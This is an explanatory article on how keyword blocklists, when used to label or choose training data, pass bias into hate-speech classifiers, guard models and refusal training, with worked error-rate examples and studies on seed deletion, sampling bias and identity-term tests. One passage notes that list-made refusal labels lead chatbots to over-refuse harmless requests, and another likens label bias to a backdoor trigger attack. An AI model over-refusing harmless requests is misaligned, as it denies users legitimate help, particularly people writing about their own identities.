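# Inherited bias when safety training labels come from keyword blocklists

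## Word blocklists and the safety systems that learn from them

A word blocklist is a list of words or phrases that a program uses to flag, remove or mark as harmful any text that contains one of them. Websites have long used blocklists to catch swearing and slurs. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, have also used them to prepare training text for those models and their safety filters. A blocklist matches words regardless of what the sentence means, so it flags some harmless text. A system trained on the results can keep making the same errors even after people stop using the list. Inherited bias is a systematic error that a trained system picks up from the way its developers obtained its training labels or texts.

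*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) quotes a tweet by a gay man who finds it "awesome to see an openly queer actor" in the lead role of a major film. The tweets in the study were collected by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online collection of hate speech vocabulary, so each contained at least one of those terms. A filter that used Hatebase as a blocklist would flag this tweet just for containing one.

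Suppose a developer goes further and uses a list containing "queer" to label the training data. The tweet is then labelled hateful, along with other tweets that contain the word. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new texts into categories, learns from these tweets that "queer" predicts the hateful label. It then flags a new sentence such as "The queer film festival opens on Friday".

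Davidson and colleagues took more care, paying people to judge each tweet. The majority judged this one neither hateful nor offensive. The classifier still got it wrong, even though the final version was trained on the whole dataset, including this tweet and its correct label. They attributed the mistake to potentially offensive words, here "gay" and "queer". We cannot tell from one tweet how much the list contributed to the error, since a classifier trained on randomly chosen tweets might have made it too. But the error suggests that human labels do not fully solve the problem.

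### Three lists and their first uses

Three lists recur in the research, and none of them began as a tool for preparing training data.

The stock image company Shutterstock used its list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), to filter search suggestions and recommendations. The company chose entries by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and admitted that the answer was subjective and a "best guess". The list covers 28 languages, including Klingon. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), a paper on how language models divide up text, counts 403 English words in the list. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) notes that model developers later used it to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models.

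The list's new purpose was much more demanding than its old one. A user can still type "sex" if a search box doesn't suggest it, but a filter that deletes every page containing the word also deletes pages on sex education. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the list over sentences about known people, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". According to *LDNOOBW V2*, a longer successor list, nobody maintains the original any more.

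The Dark Data Project and The Sentinel Project developed Hatebase to help companies, governments and charities moderate online conversation, and potentially to predict regional violence, according to Hatebase. Users supplied terms and sorted them under headings such as ethnicity or disability. *Peer to Peer Hate* (2018) retrieved 427 English terms for ethnicity and nine for sexual orientation, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports that the lexicon has 1,565 terms. Some entries, such as "India", "pancake", "bird" and "charlie", are almost always innocent in ordinary use. In *The Platform*, a statement of aims, Hatebase recommended answering hate speech rather than censoring it. Hatebase retired the service in 2022 and left the website up as an archive.

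Researchers also use a shorter list, which Davidson and colleagues cut from Hatebase because they think anyone who must use a lexicon should prefer a small, precise one to a large one that catches more. They don't say how many entries it has. Even the shorter list is not very precise. In the Common Crawl sentences, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white" as well as "slave" and "dykes".

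The third list comes from Luis von Ahn's research group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). A library guide at KPU, a Canadian university, reproduces CMU's description of the list, which says it contains more than 1,300 English terms "that could be found offensive", including some that many people would not mind. The description calls the list "a good start" for anyone who wants to block such terms on a website. The software notes *Bad words* give the exact count as 1,383. *HaT5* (2022), a paper on hate speech classifiers, reports removing 160 terms before use, mostly nationalities, places and emotions, such as "african", "arab" and "angry". Other researchers have used the list largely unchanged. *Cyberbullying or just Sarcasm?* (2024), for example, used it as the initial keyword list for a study of Reddit, while conceding that not everyone would find all the words offensive.

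### Four ways into a safety system

A blocklist influences a safety system most directly when the list itself produces the training labels. Each label then records whether a text contains a listed word, and no person judges the text. Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Learning*, describe the general technique, weak supervision, in which a short rule assigns a label when it finds, for example, a keyword, and abstains when it does not. In their news example, a rule that treats "Boston" as a sign of an American story will mislabel a story about Boston in Lincolnshire. *DeL-haTE* (2020) applies weak supervision to hate speech, computing a training signal from the numbers of hateful, offensive and positive words in each post.

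Alternatively, texts can be selected with the list and labelled by people, which produces a list-chosen sample. Davidson and colleagues used Hatebase this way. Their search found 33,458 Twitter users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets, and from these they drew about 25,000 that contained listed terms. At least three paid workers judged each tweet, and they were told that no word, however offensive, necessarily made a tweet hate speech. *HateCheck* (2020) reports 1,430 hateful tweets in the released data, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that were neither. Although people made the judgements, they saw only tweets that contained a listed word, including those they labelled "neither".

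Word lists can also remove text before pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. A rule or classifier that removes text at this point is called a pretraining filter. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides these filters into those that use web addresses, word lists or classifiers. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch language model, reports dropping every document that contained any word on its list, which deliberately included ambiguous words such as "zak" (a bag, or an insult). Filtering by word list involves no labels, but it affects the model by leaving gaps in its training data.

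It is hard to know how many current models have such a gap. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and classified T5 (trained on C4), Falcon and Gemma as using rule-based filtering, which includes word lists and other simple rules. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of how the developers filtered harmful text, so outsiders cannot tell from those reports whether a word list was used.

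Finally, a list can block text at run time, while people are using the system. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, had a list of 1,170 banned words. In NYU's *Banned*, the researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt calls it "really just a list of bad words" and suggests that some entries were there to avoid embarrassment more than to protect anyone from offence. A run-time block can be just as crude as a pretraining filter, but the model does not learn from it. Delete the entry and the error stops. When a list has shaped the labels, the sample or the pretraining text, its effects lie in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and editing the list afterwards does not change them. (If a developer later trained a model on a log of blocked texts, the list would be making labels after all.)

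### How the systems use labelled examples

A classifier begins as a formula with adjustable weights. Davidson and colleagues represented each tweet as a set of numbers, including the frequency of single words and short word sequences, a sentiment score and the number of hashtags. Their formula combined these into a probability for each category. Over thousands of examples, training compares the predicted category with the label and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. It doesn't check whether the labels are right. If most texts that contain a given word are labeled "hateful", a large weight on that word is an easy way to match the labels.

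A guard model does a similar job but is built from a language model. It checks prompts or answers and marks them safe or unsafe. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, each labelled with the correct verdict and usually a category of harm. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examine three guard models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B uses fourteen risk categories derived from the company's usage policy. MD-Judge uses 66 categories, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for cases that depend on context. The researchers report no word list behind the training labels for any of the three. A list could still have affected these models indirectly, by removing text from the pretraining data of the language models they were built from.

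Refusal training teaches the chatbot itself to decline certain requests. Developers collect requests, mark the ones the model should decline, and pair those with refusals and the rest with helpful answers. Training then makes those responses more likely. In another common form, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training favours the answer they prefer. Either way, the chatbot has to generalise from examples to requests it has never seen. If a blocklist, or a classifier trained on one, had marked the requests, some harmless ones would be paired with refusals. The likely result is over-refusal, in which a language model declines a harmless request.

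### Which harmless texts, and how to count them

Over-blocking means flagging, removing or refusing harmless text. Some kinds of language are more likely to be over-blocked than others, including identity terms and reclaimed slurs. Identity terms are words that name a social group, such as "gay" in the tweet about the film. Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves with a friendly or proud meaning. In the same tweet, a gay man uses "queer", a word with a long history as an insult, to praise casting.

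African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among Black Americans, has its own grammar and vocabulary. In AAE, for example, "they be lying" means that they lie habitually. A word list can flag AAE speakers' text because of its vocabulary, though not its grammar. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the Shutterstock list contains the variant of the N-word that ends in "-a". Davidson and colleagues point out that some African Americans use that word in everyday conversation online.

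Two rates describe how well a system separates harmful from harmless text. The table uses made-up counts for 1,000 texts.

| Texts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless, no identity term | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Harmless, with an identity term | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful texts that the system flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. A tolerable overall score can completely hide large differences between groups of texts. Here, the false positive rate is 5% for harmless texts without an identity term and 50% for those with one, so someone who writes about being gay would face ten times the risk of a wrongful flag.

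A third measure, precision, is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 170, or 47%. In the study by Davidson and colleagues, workers judged tweets containing Hatebase terms, and by majority vote only 5% were hate speech and another 76% were offensive. The list's precision was therefore about 5% for hate speech and about 81% for offensive language in general. Calculating its false positive rate would also require harmless tweets without any listed words, which a sample chosen by the list does not contain.

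Lists also miss much of the language they are meant to catch. *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* (Sood, Antin and Churchill) describes the recall of list-based systems as very poor, because writers misspell and disguise words and slang keeps changing. Lists can also miss hateful text that contains no slur.

### Why people use lists anyway

People who publish and use these lists tend to know about the errors. IFTAS, a trust-and-safety organisation, links to several lists for restricting text or sending it to human review. On the same page, it warns about reclaimed words and the difference between calling someone a slur and reporting having been called one. The Dutch developers called their list strict and planned to refine it. They accepted the losses because they were further training an existing model and cared more about the quality of the text than about keeping all of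 it.

The most obvious reason to label text with keywords is cost. Human labelling requires recruiting and training people, and often paying several to read the same text. Castro-González and colleagues observe that keyword rules run on any ordinary laptop and can label a very large dataset quickly. *DeL-haTE* used keyword rules mainly to get more training data, since social media supplies far more unlabelled posts than anyone could pay people to read.

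Lists are also easy to inspect. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) makes this point in the context of European law, arguing that where detection may lead to punishment, a person accused of hate speech should be able to see why the system flagged the text and contest a mistake. With a list, the matching word is the complete explanation. The alternatives are often harder to inspect. *Toxicity of the Commons* describes many of the classifiers that developers have used to filter pretraining data as proprietary black boxes.

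This is a good argument for a list that people apply directly and can correct, but a much weaker one for a list that supplies training data. A classifier trained on the list's labels stores what it learned in weights, so it has no entry for "queer" that an accused person could point to or a developer could delete. It may also respond to words that were never on the list.

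## How word lists distort training labels

A label made from a word list L depends only on whether the text contains at least one word from L. The label is 1 (harmful) if it does and 0 (harmless) if it doesn't.

Suppose a classifier fits such labels perfectly, so that it outputs 1 for every text with a listed word and 0 for every text without one. However elaborate the classifier is, it now does exactly what the list does. It has relearned L, and it has learned nothing else about harm. Its false positive rate for any group of writers then has a simple form:

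False positive rate for group g = the share of g's harmless texts that contain a word from L.

This formula does not include how much harmful text a group writes, so two groups that behave equally well can face very different risks of a wrongful flag just because they use different words.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each write 10,000 posts, and 200 of each group's posts are harmful. Words on the blocklist appear in 60% of each group's harmful posts. They also appear in 1% of group A's harmless posts and 8% of group B's, perhaps because group B uses one of the words as a greeting.

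| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful posts with a listed word | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless posts | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Harmless posts with a listed word | 98 | 784 |
| All posts that the list marks harmful | 218 | 904 |
| Share of those that really are harmful | 55% | 13% |

A classifier that has relearned the list catches harmful posts equally often in both groups, but it is eight times as likely to flag a harmless post from group B as one from group A.

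The usual test would not reveal the problem. Developers normally set aside some labelled texts and check the classifier's output against them. If the list labelled those texts too, the classifier scores 100%. Even a test against correct labels gives a reassuring figure, because the classifier is right about 94.8% of the 20,000 posts. (A program that never flagged anything would be right about 98%.)

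Real lists can have far higher false positive rates than the one in this example. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) used three lexicons to count abusive words in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and measure how explicit the abuse was. The comments were already labeled for abuse. Razo and Kübler did not make labels from the lexicons, and no list is known to have shaped the original ones. But their counts show how each lexicon would perform as a blocklist.

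| Lexicon | Abusive comments with a match | Harmless comments with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 151 words, vetted by three native speakers | 64% | 15% |
| 551 words | 80% | 41% |
| 2,989 words, extended by a classifier | 91% | 77% |

The longest lexicon would mark more than three quarters of the harmless comments as harmful. The native speakers had disagreed with 269 entries in the mid-length lexicon, including "aloof" and "gossip". Vetting greatly reduced the errors, but those that remained were uneven. When Razo and Kübler sampled comments that mentioned contentious subjects such as immigration or feminism, the shortest lexicon matched 25% of the harmless ones, up from 15%, so people who discuss those subjects are in the position of group B.

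In practice, a classifier won't fit the labels perfectly. It uses every word in a text as input, so it can also learn to associate words that are not on the list with harm. In the two-group example, the list marks 9.0% of group B's posts as harmful and 2.2% of group A's, although the true share is 2% in both. Suppose one street name appears only in group B's posts and another only in group A's, each spread evenly across the group's posts. Posts containing group B's street name will be labelled harmful about four times as often as posts containing group A's, so the classifier can learn to treat group B's street name as a slight sign of harm.

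### Why random mistakes do less damage

Wrong labels need not ruin a classifier. Suppose careless workers mislabel harmless texts with probability a and harmful texts with probability b, and their slips have nothing to do with the wording. Let p be the true chance that a text with a certain wording is harmful. The share of such texts that end up with a harmful label is then

a + (1 − a − b) × p.

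As long as a and b add up to less than 1, this share rises with p, meaning that wording that is more often harmful gets the harmful label more often. With enough examples, a classifier can then rank texts in the right order. Group B's error rates, 8% for harmless posts and 40% for harmful ones, meet this condition because they add up to 0.48. But this reasoning assumes random errors, and a word list's errors depend on the wording. The list labels either all texts with a given wording harmful or none of them, so the share is 100% or 0% regardless of p.

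*Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) compares the two kinds of error in seed matching, a form of weak supervision. A user supplies a few "seed" words for each category, and a program labels each document with the category whose seed words appear most often in it. The method resembles a blocklist with one list for every category, except that it leaves documents without any seed words unlabelled.

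Across six datasets of news articles, newsgroup messages and film reviews, between 11% and 32% of the labels from seed matching were wrong. It labeled a newsgroup message about pointless car options "computer" because the message mentioned power windows, and it labeled a message about an abortion protest "science" because the message mentioned a circuit judge.

Developers often deal with noisy labels by training a classifier on all of them and keeping only the labels to which it assigns high probability, or confidence. This works if high-confidence labels tend to be correct. To find out when that holds, Dong and colleagues built a comparison set by randomly flipping some of the true labels of the same documents, so that the error rates matched those of the seed-word labels overall, within each category and between every pair of categories. When a classifier was trained on the randomly flipped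 labels, the labels to which it assigned high confidence were mostly correct, but a classifier trained on the seed-word labels assigned high confidence to any text with a matching seed word, whether or not the label was correct.

Both sets contained the same number of errors, so the difference arose because a visible word predicted the errors in one of them. Dong and colleagues call this label bias and compare it to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger word in training documents and changes their labels so that the finished model gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. A blocklist has much the same effect, even though no one plants a trigger deliberately.

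Their first remedy is seed deletion. Before training, they delete from each document the seed words that match its label. The message about car options keeps its label "computer" but loses the word "windows". The classifier then has to rely on other evidence for the label, and the rest of the message, which is about cruise control and power seats, contains little. The message therefore gets a low confidence score, and the selection step discards its wrong label.

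Sometimes the seed words are private or lost. For that case Dong and colleagues delete words at random, removing each word with probability p. Deletion succeeds if every seed word disappears and at least one word that points to the true category survives. For a document with s seed words and c words that point to the true category, the chance of success, which they call the seed-deletion rate, is

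r = pˢ × (1 − pᶜ).

The first factor is the probability of deleting every seed word, and the second is the probability of keeping at least one useful word. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives the best deletion probability, p = (s / (s + c))^(1/c).

For a typical short news item in the data, with one seed word and about 27 useful words, the best deletion rate under the formula is 88%, which succeeds 85% of the time. For a long *New York Times* article with about 462 useful words, the best rate is 98.7%, which leaves around a dozen words out of 900 and succeeds 98.5% of the time. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the calculation counts every word as useful except punctuation and common function words. Still, accuracy in the experiments peaked at deletion rates of roughly 90% or more, and at lower rates for shorter texts than for longer ones, as the formula predicts.

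Dong and colleagues selected the most trusted half of the labels, trained a classifier on them, and had it label the remaining documents over five rounds. The next table gives the accuracy of the final classifiers.

| Dataset | Wrong seed labels | Accuracy with seed deletion | Accuracy with random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 16% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 13% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
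| *New York Times*, 5 topics | 11% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 26% | 73.7% | 76.3% |
| *New York Times*, 26 topics | 32% | 81.7% | 84.6% |

On the newsgroup data with five topics, training on all the seed labels gave 80.1%, and training on only the correct ones gave 90.6%, though no developer would know which labels were correct. Seed deletion closed more than half of that gap. On the *New York Times* data with 26 topics, deletion improved accuracy by about 40 percentage points over selection by ordinary confidence. More elaborate methods did not always do better. ClassKG, which builds a graph of related keywords, reached 92% on the *New York Times* data but only 80% on the newsgroup data.

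In Dong and colleagues' experiments, deleting words at random helped mostly by removing seed words. It might also have helped by making training harder, which often prevents a model from memorising its examples. To check this, they deleted words at random but always kept the seeds. Accuracy fell significantly, although each document kept only one or two more words than before. When they removed all the seeds first, further random deletion improved accuracy only a little.

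### What carries over to safety labels

The mechanism does not depend on news or newsgroup text. A word that sets the label also predicts it best, whether the category is "computer" or "harmful". It is less certain that deletion would work as well for harm.

Random deletion is less reliable on short posts. For a social media post with one listed word and eight useful ones, the formula gives a best deletion rate of 76%, and even then the chance of success is only 68%. It is also harder to define a useful word when the label is harm rather than topic. A message about cars contains many car words, any of which will do, but whether a post is harmful can depend on a couple of small words. In the tweet about the queer actor, "as a gay man" shows who is speaking, and random deletion would often remove that phrase.

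The errors in the two-group example are also more concentrated. Only 5% of all labels are wrong, compared with 32% in the worst dataset that Dong and colleagues used, but 79% of the *harmful* labels are wrong. Deleting the listed words would still help. The harmful label is on 60% of the posts with harmful wording, 8% of group B's harmless posts and 1% of group A's. A classifier that could recognise harmful wording without the listed words would therefore rank harmful posts highest. But it would still rank group B's harmless posts above group A's, and when the wording didn't make clear whether a post was harmful, any sign that it came from group B would make a flag more likely.

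Deletion doesn't help with the 160 harmful posts that the list missed in the example, either, because they are labeled "harmless" and contain no listed word to delete. It may also fail when the list's influence is indirect. Dong and colleagues tried random deletion on labels from X-Class, which compares the meanings of documents and category names instead of matching words, and saw no significant improvement. A developer who takes labels from an older classifier that was trained on a list could well have the same problem.

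Research on hate speech offers some direct evidence. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023) compares several methods of this kind and concludes that the accuracy of the automatic labels affects the final classifier more than the type of model does. It also lists the words that X-Class gathered for the category "racist". They include "fascist" and "hatred", but also "minority", "religion", "culture" and "population", which anyone writing about immigration might use.

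According to *A Web of Hate* (2017), keyword rules also label posts by people looking for help as hateful, because hateful communities and the support communities for their targets share a vocabulary. The study proposes collecting training examples from forums whose members openly identify as hateful, and reports that this produces better classifiers. This avoids relying on the shared vocabulary, but it assumes that ordinary chatter in those forums doesn't matter much.

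### Texts that a list chooses and people label

Suppose the developer in the two-group example drops the list-made labels and pays people to read the 1,122 posts that the list marked, and these readers judge every post correctly. The developer then has a sample that was chosen by the list but labeled perfectly, with 240 harmful posts and 882 harmless ones.

This is an improvement for posts that contain a listed word. The sample correctly shows that such posts are harmful 55% of the time in group A and 13% of the time in group B, a difference the list could not express. But the classifier has to extrapolate to the other 94% of posts, because none of them are in the sample. Fewer than 1% of those posts are harmful, compared with 21% in the sample. The burden may even shift from group B to group A. More than half of group A's posts in the sample are harmful, so ordinary words in group A's posts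 now look more suspicious than those in group B's, whereas list-made labels had the opposite effect.

A developer can add randomly chosen posts to show the classifier what ordinary text looks like, but the listed words then become strong predictors of harm. Posts with a listed word are harmful 21% of the time, compared with 0.85% for posts without one, a ratio of 25 to 1. The labels are correct, so a classifier that gives listed words a large weight is right on average. But unless it also learns to recognise group B's harmless uses of those words, it will behave much like the original list.

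Three early Twitter datasets show how this works in practice. In all three, people labelled the tweets, and a word list helped to choose them, to varying degrees.

*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) used a list of 17 search terms to collect tweets. A few were slurs. Others were neutral words such as "immigrant", or topics that tended to attract abuse, including "gamergate" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cookery show *My Kitchen Rules*. The searches retrieved 136,052 tweets over two months. Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of these, and an outside annotator then reviewed their labels.

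Davidson and colleagues used Hatebase terms to find all of their tweets. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) relied on word lists much less in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. They estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the definition, so a purely random sample would contain very few examples. They also recognised that choosing tweets by hate words biases a dataset. As a compromise, they took seven eighths of their 80,000 tweets at random from 32 million collected over eleven days in 2017. The remaining eighth had to contain a word from Hatebase or a dictionary of swear words, and a program had to rate their tone as strongly negative. Five paid workers judged each tweet in the dataset.

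| Dataset | Share chosen with a list | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | All | 20% sexist, 12% racist, 68% neither |
| Davidson and colleagues | All | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive, 17% neither |
| Founta and colleagues | One eighth | 11% abusive, 7.5% hateful, 59% normal, 22.5% spam |

As far as the paper indicates, the workers who labelled the data for Founta and colleagues did not know which tweets the list had chosen, but their labels differed sharply between the two parts. In a comparison of 10,000 tweets from each part, abusive and hateful labels made up almost half of the total, with only about 4% in the random part. Most examples of abuse in that comparison contained a word from one of the two dictionaries because the researchers had required one. A classifier trained on such data can learn the dictionaries' words without being given the dictionaries.

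A classifier trained on the dataset from Davidson and colleagues made a different mistake by relying on strong language to detect hate speech. It recognised only 61% of the hateful tweets, and those it wrongly labelled "neither" tended to lack slurs and swear words. The tweets it most confidently labelled "neither" were innocuous ones that had entered the sample through harmless Hatebase terms such as "bird". Davidson and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for hateful training texts without relying on particular keywords.

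### How "football" became a sign of abuse

The clearest evidence that a list can mislead a classifier about words *not* on the list comes from Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*. After merging the labels into "abusive" and "not abusive", they trained the same type of classifier on six datasets. For two of the Twitter datasets, they ranked words by how much more often each word occurred in abusive tweets than chance would predict.

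In the data from Founta and colleagues, the top ten words were almost all swear words and insults. In the data from Waseem and Hovy, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". None of the 17 search terms was about sport, but the dataset had many tweets about women as football commentators, often sexist, and hardly any ordinary tweets about football.

Wiegand and colleagues then collected 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport" and classified them with the model trained on Waseem and Hovy's data. The model labeled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. Even if the model caught every abusive tweet, its false positive rate on these tweets was at least 68%.

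The labels of the sexist tweets about commentators may all have been correct. The error came from the football tweets that nobody had collected.

Wiegand and colleagues also tried the simple fix of deleting the search terms from the training texts, as in seed deletion. Trained and tested on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a single number out of 100, of 80.5. Without the 17 search terms it scored 76.3, so it could still sort the tweets rather well from the remaining words. When the researchers instead removed 25 topic words they judged unrelated to abuse, such as "football" and "announcer", the score was lower still, at 74.7.

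These drops are only an approximate measure of the bias. Some of the search terms were slurs, which are legitimate evidence of abuse, so removing them would lower a good classifier's score too. Wiegand and colleagues also picked the 25 topic words by hand from the 100 most strongly associated words, so others certainly remained. Still, the comparison explains why deletion worked better for Dong and colleagues. Their seed words had caused the wrong labels, and most of the text left after deleting them indicated the right topic. When a sample is collected with a word list, the search terms determine which texts are included, and therefore which other words appear in the sample. Deleting "MKR" from a tweet about a contestant, for example, leaves her name, the dish and the complaint.

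Individual writers also leave patterns in the data that a classifier can learn. Waseem and Hovy reported that nine users had written all 1,972 racist tweets in their data. Wiegand and colleagues found that one of the nine had written 99% of them, and that two users had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets. A classifier could score well on this data by recognising the style and favourite subjects of three people. Some researchers had given their classifiers information about who wrote each tweet and reported better results, but they had tested only on this dataset.

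Testing a classifier on a dataset from another source can expose such shortcuts. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets dropped from 80.5 to 60.9 on the tweets from Founta and colleagues. A classifier trained on the Founta tweets dropped only from 87.3 to 84.7 when Wiegand and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia comments. Part of the larger drop must come from different definitions, since Waseem and Hovy were looking for racism and sexism, not abuse in general. The football test doesn't have this weakness, because few people would call an ordinary tweet about football abusive under any definition.

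Razo and Kübler questioned how much of the difference between the six datasets came from sampling. The datasets included Wikipedia comments, tweets and Facebook posts, and some kinds of text may be harder to classify. So they drew random samples and samples chosen by topic words from the same source, with 20,000 comments in each. In Wikipedia comments, the F1 score for the abusive class was 65.6 with random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. In a larger collection of comments from the platform Civil Comments, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect in both sources, but the scores differed much more between sources than between sampling methods, so Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text matters more.

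That correction to the comparison across the six datasets is fair, but it does not refute the football result. Razo and Kübler tested each classifier on comments from the same sample it was trained on. A shortcut that works throughout a sample raises the score on such a test, and only testing on outside texts can show how many false positives it causes. Razo and Kübler also drew on collections that already covered a wide range of subjects, so they could not have recreated a dataset in which one person wrote nearly all the racist tweets.

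### Wrong labels or the wrong texts

Label bias and sampling bias can produce the same symptom, a classifier that reacts to particular words whatever they mean in context. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), treats this over-reliance on words as a consequence of how people sample and label the data. The symptom alone doesn't show which bias caused it, or whether a word list was involved. For instance, *Lost in Moderation*, by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), found that five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI and Amazon, often relied on words like "black" to predict hate speech, though no list is known to have produced those services' training labels.

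Human labels can contain both kinds of bias, because people sometimes label text by the words it contains, as a blocklist does. Under the first of Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria, a tweet is offensive if it "uses a sexist or racial slur". Applied literally, this criterion works like a blocklist, so it also covers tweets that quote a slur to complain about it. Davidson and colleagues warned their workers against judging tweets by their words alone, but the workers still labelled as hate speech a tweet that asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name "redskins". The researchers suspected that the workers had skimmed the tweet and reacted to the words.

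A sample chosen with a word list can, however, include many harmless uses of offensive words, which random tweets rarely contain. Waseem and Hovy gave this as a reason for searching for contentious terms. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) lends their argument some support. The study distinguishes a dataset's keyword-intensity, roughly how common keywords are in it, from its keyword-dependency, roughly how closely the labels follow them. High dependency always made classifiers worse, while high intensity had mixed effects but helped them recognise harmless uses of keywords. So the labels in a sample full of listed words need not reproduce the list, provided that people judged the words in context and many of the uses were harmless.

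Even a long keyword list can produce a sample dominated by a few terms. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) re-examined tweets collected using thousands of terms from Hatebase. A few of those terms are far more common on Twitter than the rest, so they brought in most of the tweets. Some were everyday words among speakers of African American English, who were over-represented as a result, and classifiers trained on the data flagged tweets in that dialect more often. The researchers blamed both the keywords and the annotators' biases, but their experiment could not separate the two.

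The distinction matters most when repairing a dataset. If the labels are wrong, as they are for group B's 784 harmless posts, someone has to judge the posts again, because collecting more and labelling them with the same list repeats the error. Relabelling does little when the problem is which texts were collected. A second reader could confirm every label on the sexist tweets about commentators, and "football" would still look like a sign of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding random tweets that contain such words, since almost all of them will be harmless. They concede that doing this for "announcer", "commentator", "football" and "sport" would not completely fix Waseem and Hovy's dataset, because it contains other misleading words that nobody has identified yet.

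## Identity terms mistaken for signs of harm

Words that name groups of people can mislead a classifier the way "football" did. "Gay" turns up in a lot of abuse because abusers target gay people. If harmless uses of the word are scarce in the training data, a classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, even if no blocklist contains it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of this problem. The team, at Google's Jigsaw unit, trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not, where toxic meant rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. No word list is known to have been used to choose the comments or set the labels, yet early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to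 sentences such as "I am a gay man". Slides about the work, published by Data Council, show a score of 0.82 out of 1 for a sentence announcing the start of a gay and lesbian film festival.

Dixon and colleagues traced the error to how often each term appeared in toxic comments. The last column below is a rough calculation from their figures, assuming that 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in their test data.

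| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

If a blocklist containing "gay" had produced the labels, the figure for "gay" in the last column would be 100%. Human labelers marked roughly four in ten comments containing the word as harmless, and a classifier that sees enough of these comments can learn which contexts are innocent. Adding harmless sentences about gay people to blocklist-labeled data would not help until the developer took the word off the list, because the blocklist would label those sentences harmful too.

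A list can also create the association without containing the identity term. If a developer searches for anti-gay slurs, many of the texts found will also contain "gay", and most of those will be hostile. Garg and colleagues warn that collecting data this way can bias a system against the community it is meant to protect. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists several possible causes of the bias, including how comments are selected for labelling, the mix of people who write online, and the raters' prejudices.

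### Testing with templates

Dixon and colleagues' general test set contained 31,866 comments. By the figures above, only about 70 of them would have been harmless comments containing "gay", too few to affect the overall score much.

They therefore wrote sentence templates with a blank for an identity term, and filled the blank with each of 51 terms. Whichever term goes in, "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. This produced 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, an unbiased classifier should make the same errors for all of them.

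Their first measure adds up the differences in the false positive rate (FPR):

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over all terms t.

FPR is the false positive rate for all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate for those that contain term t. A total of zero means that every term has the same rate. A second measure makes the same comparison for the false negative rate, the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

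Both measures require a threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Some websites instead use the scores to decide which comments moderators read first, so Dixon and colleagues added a measure that doesn't need a threshold. It builds on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

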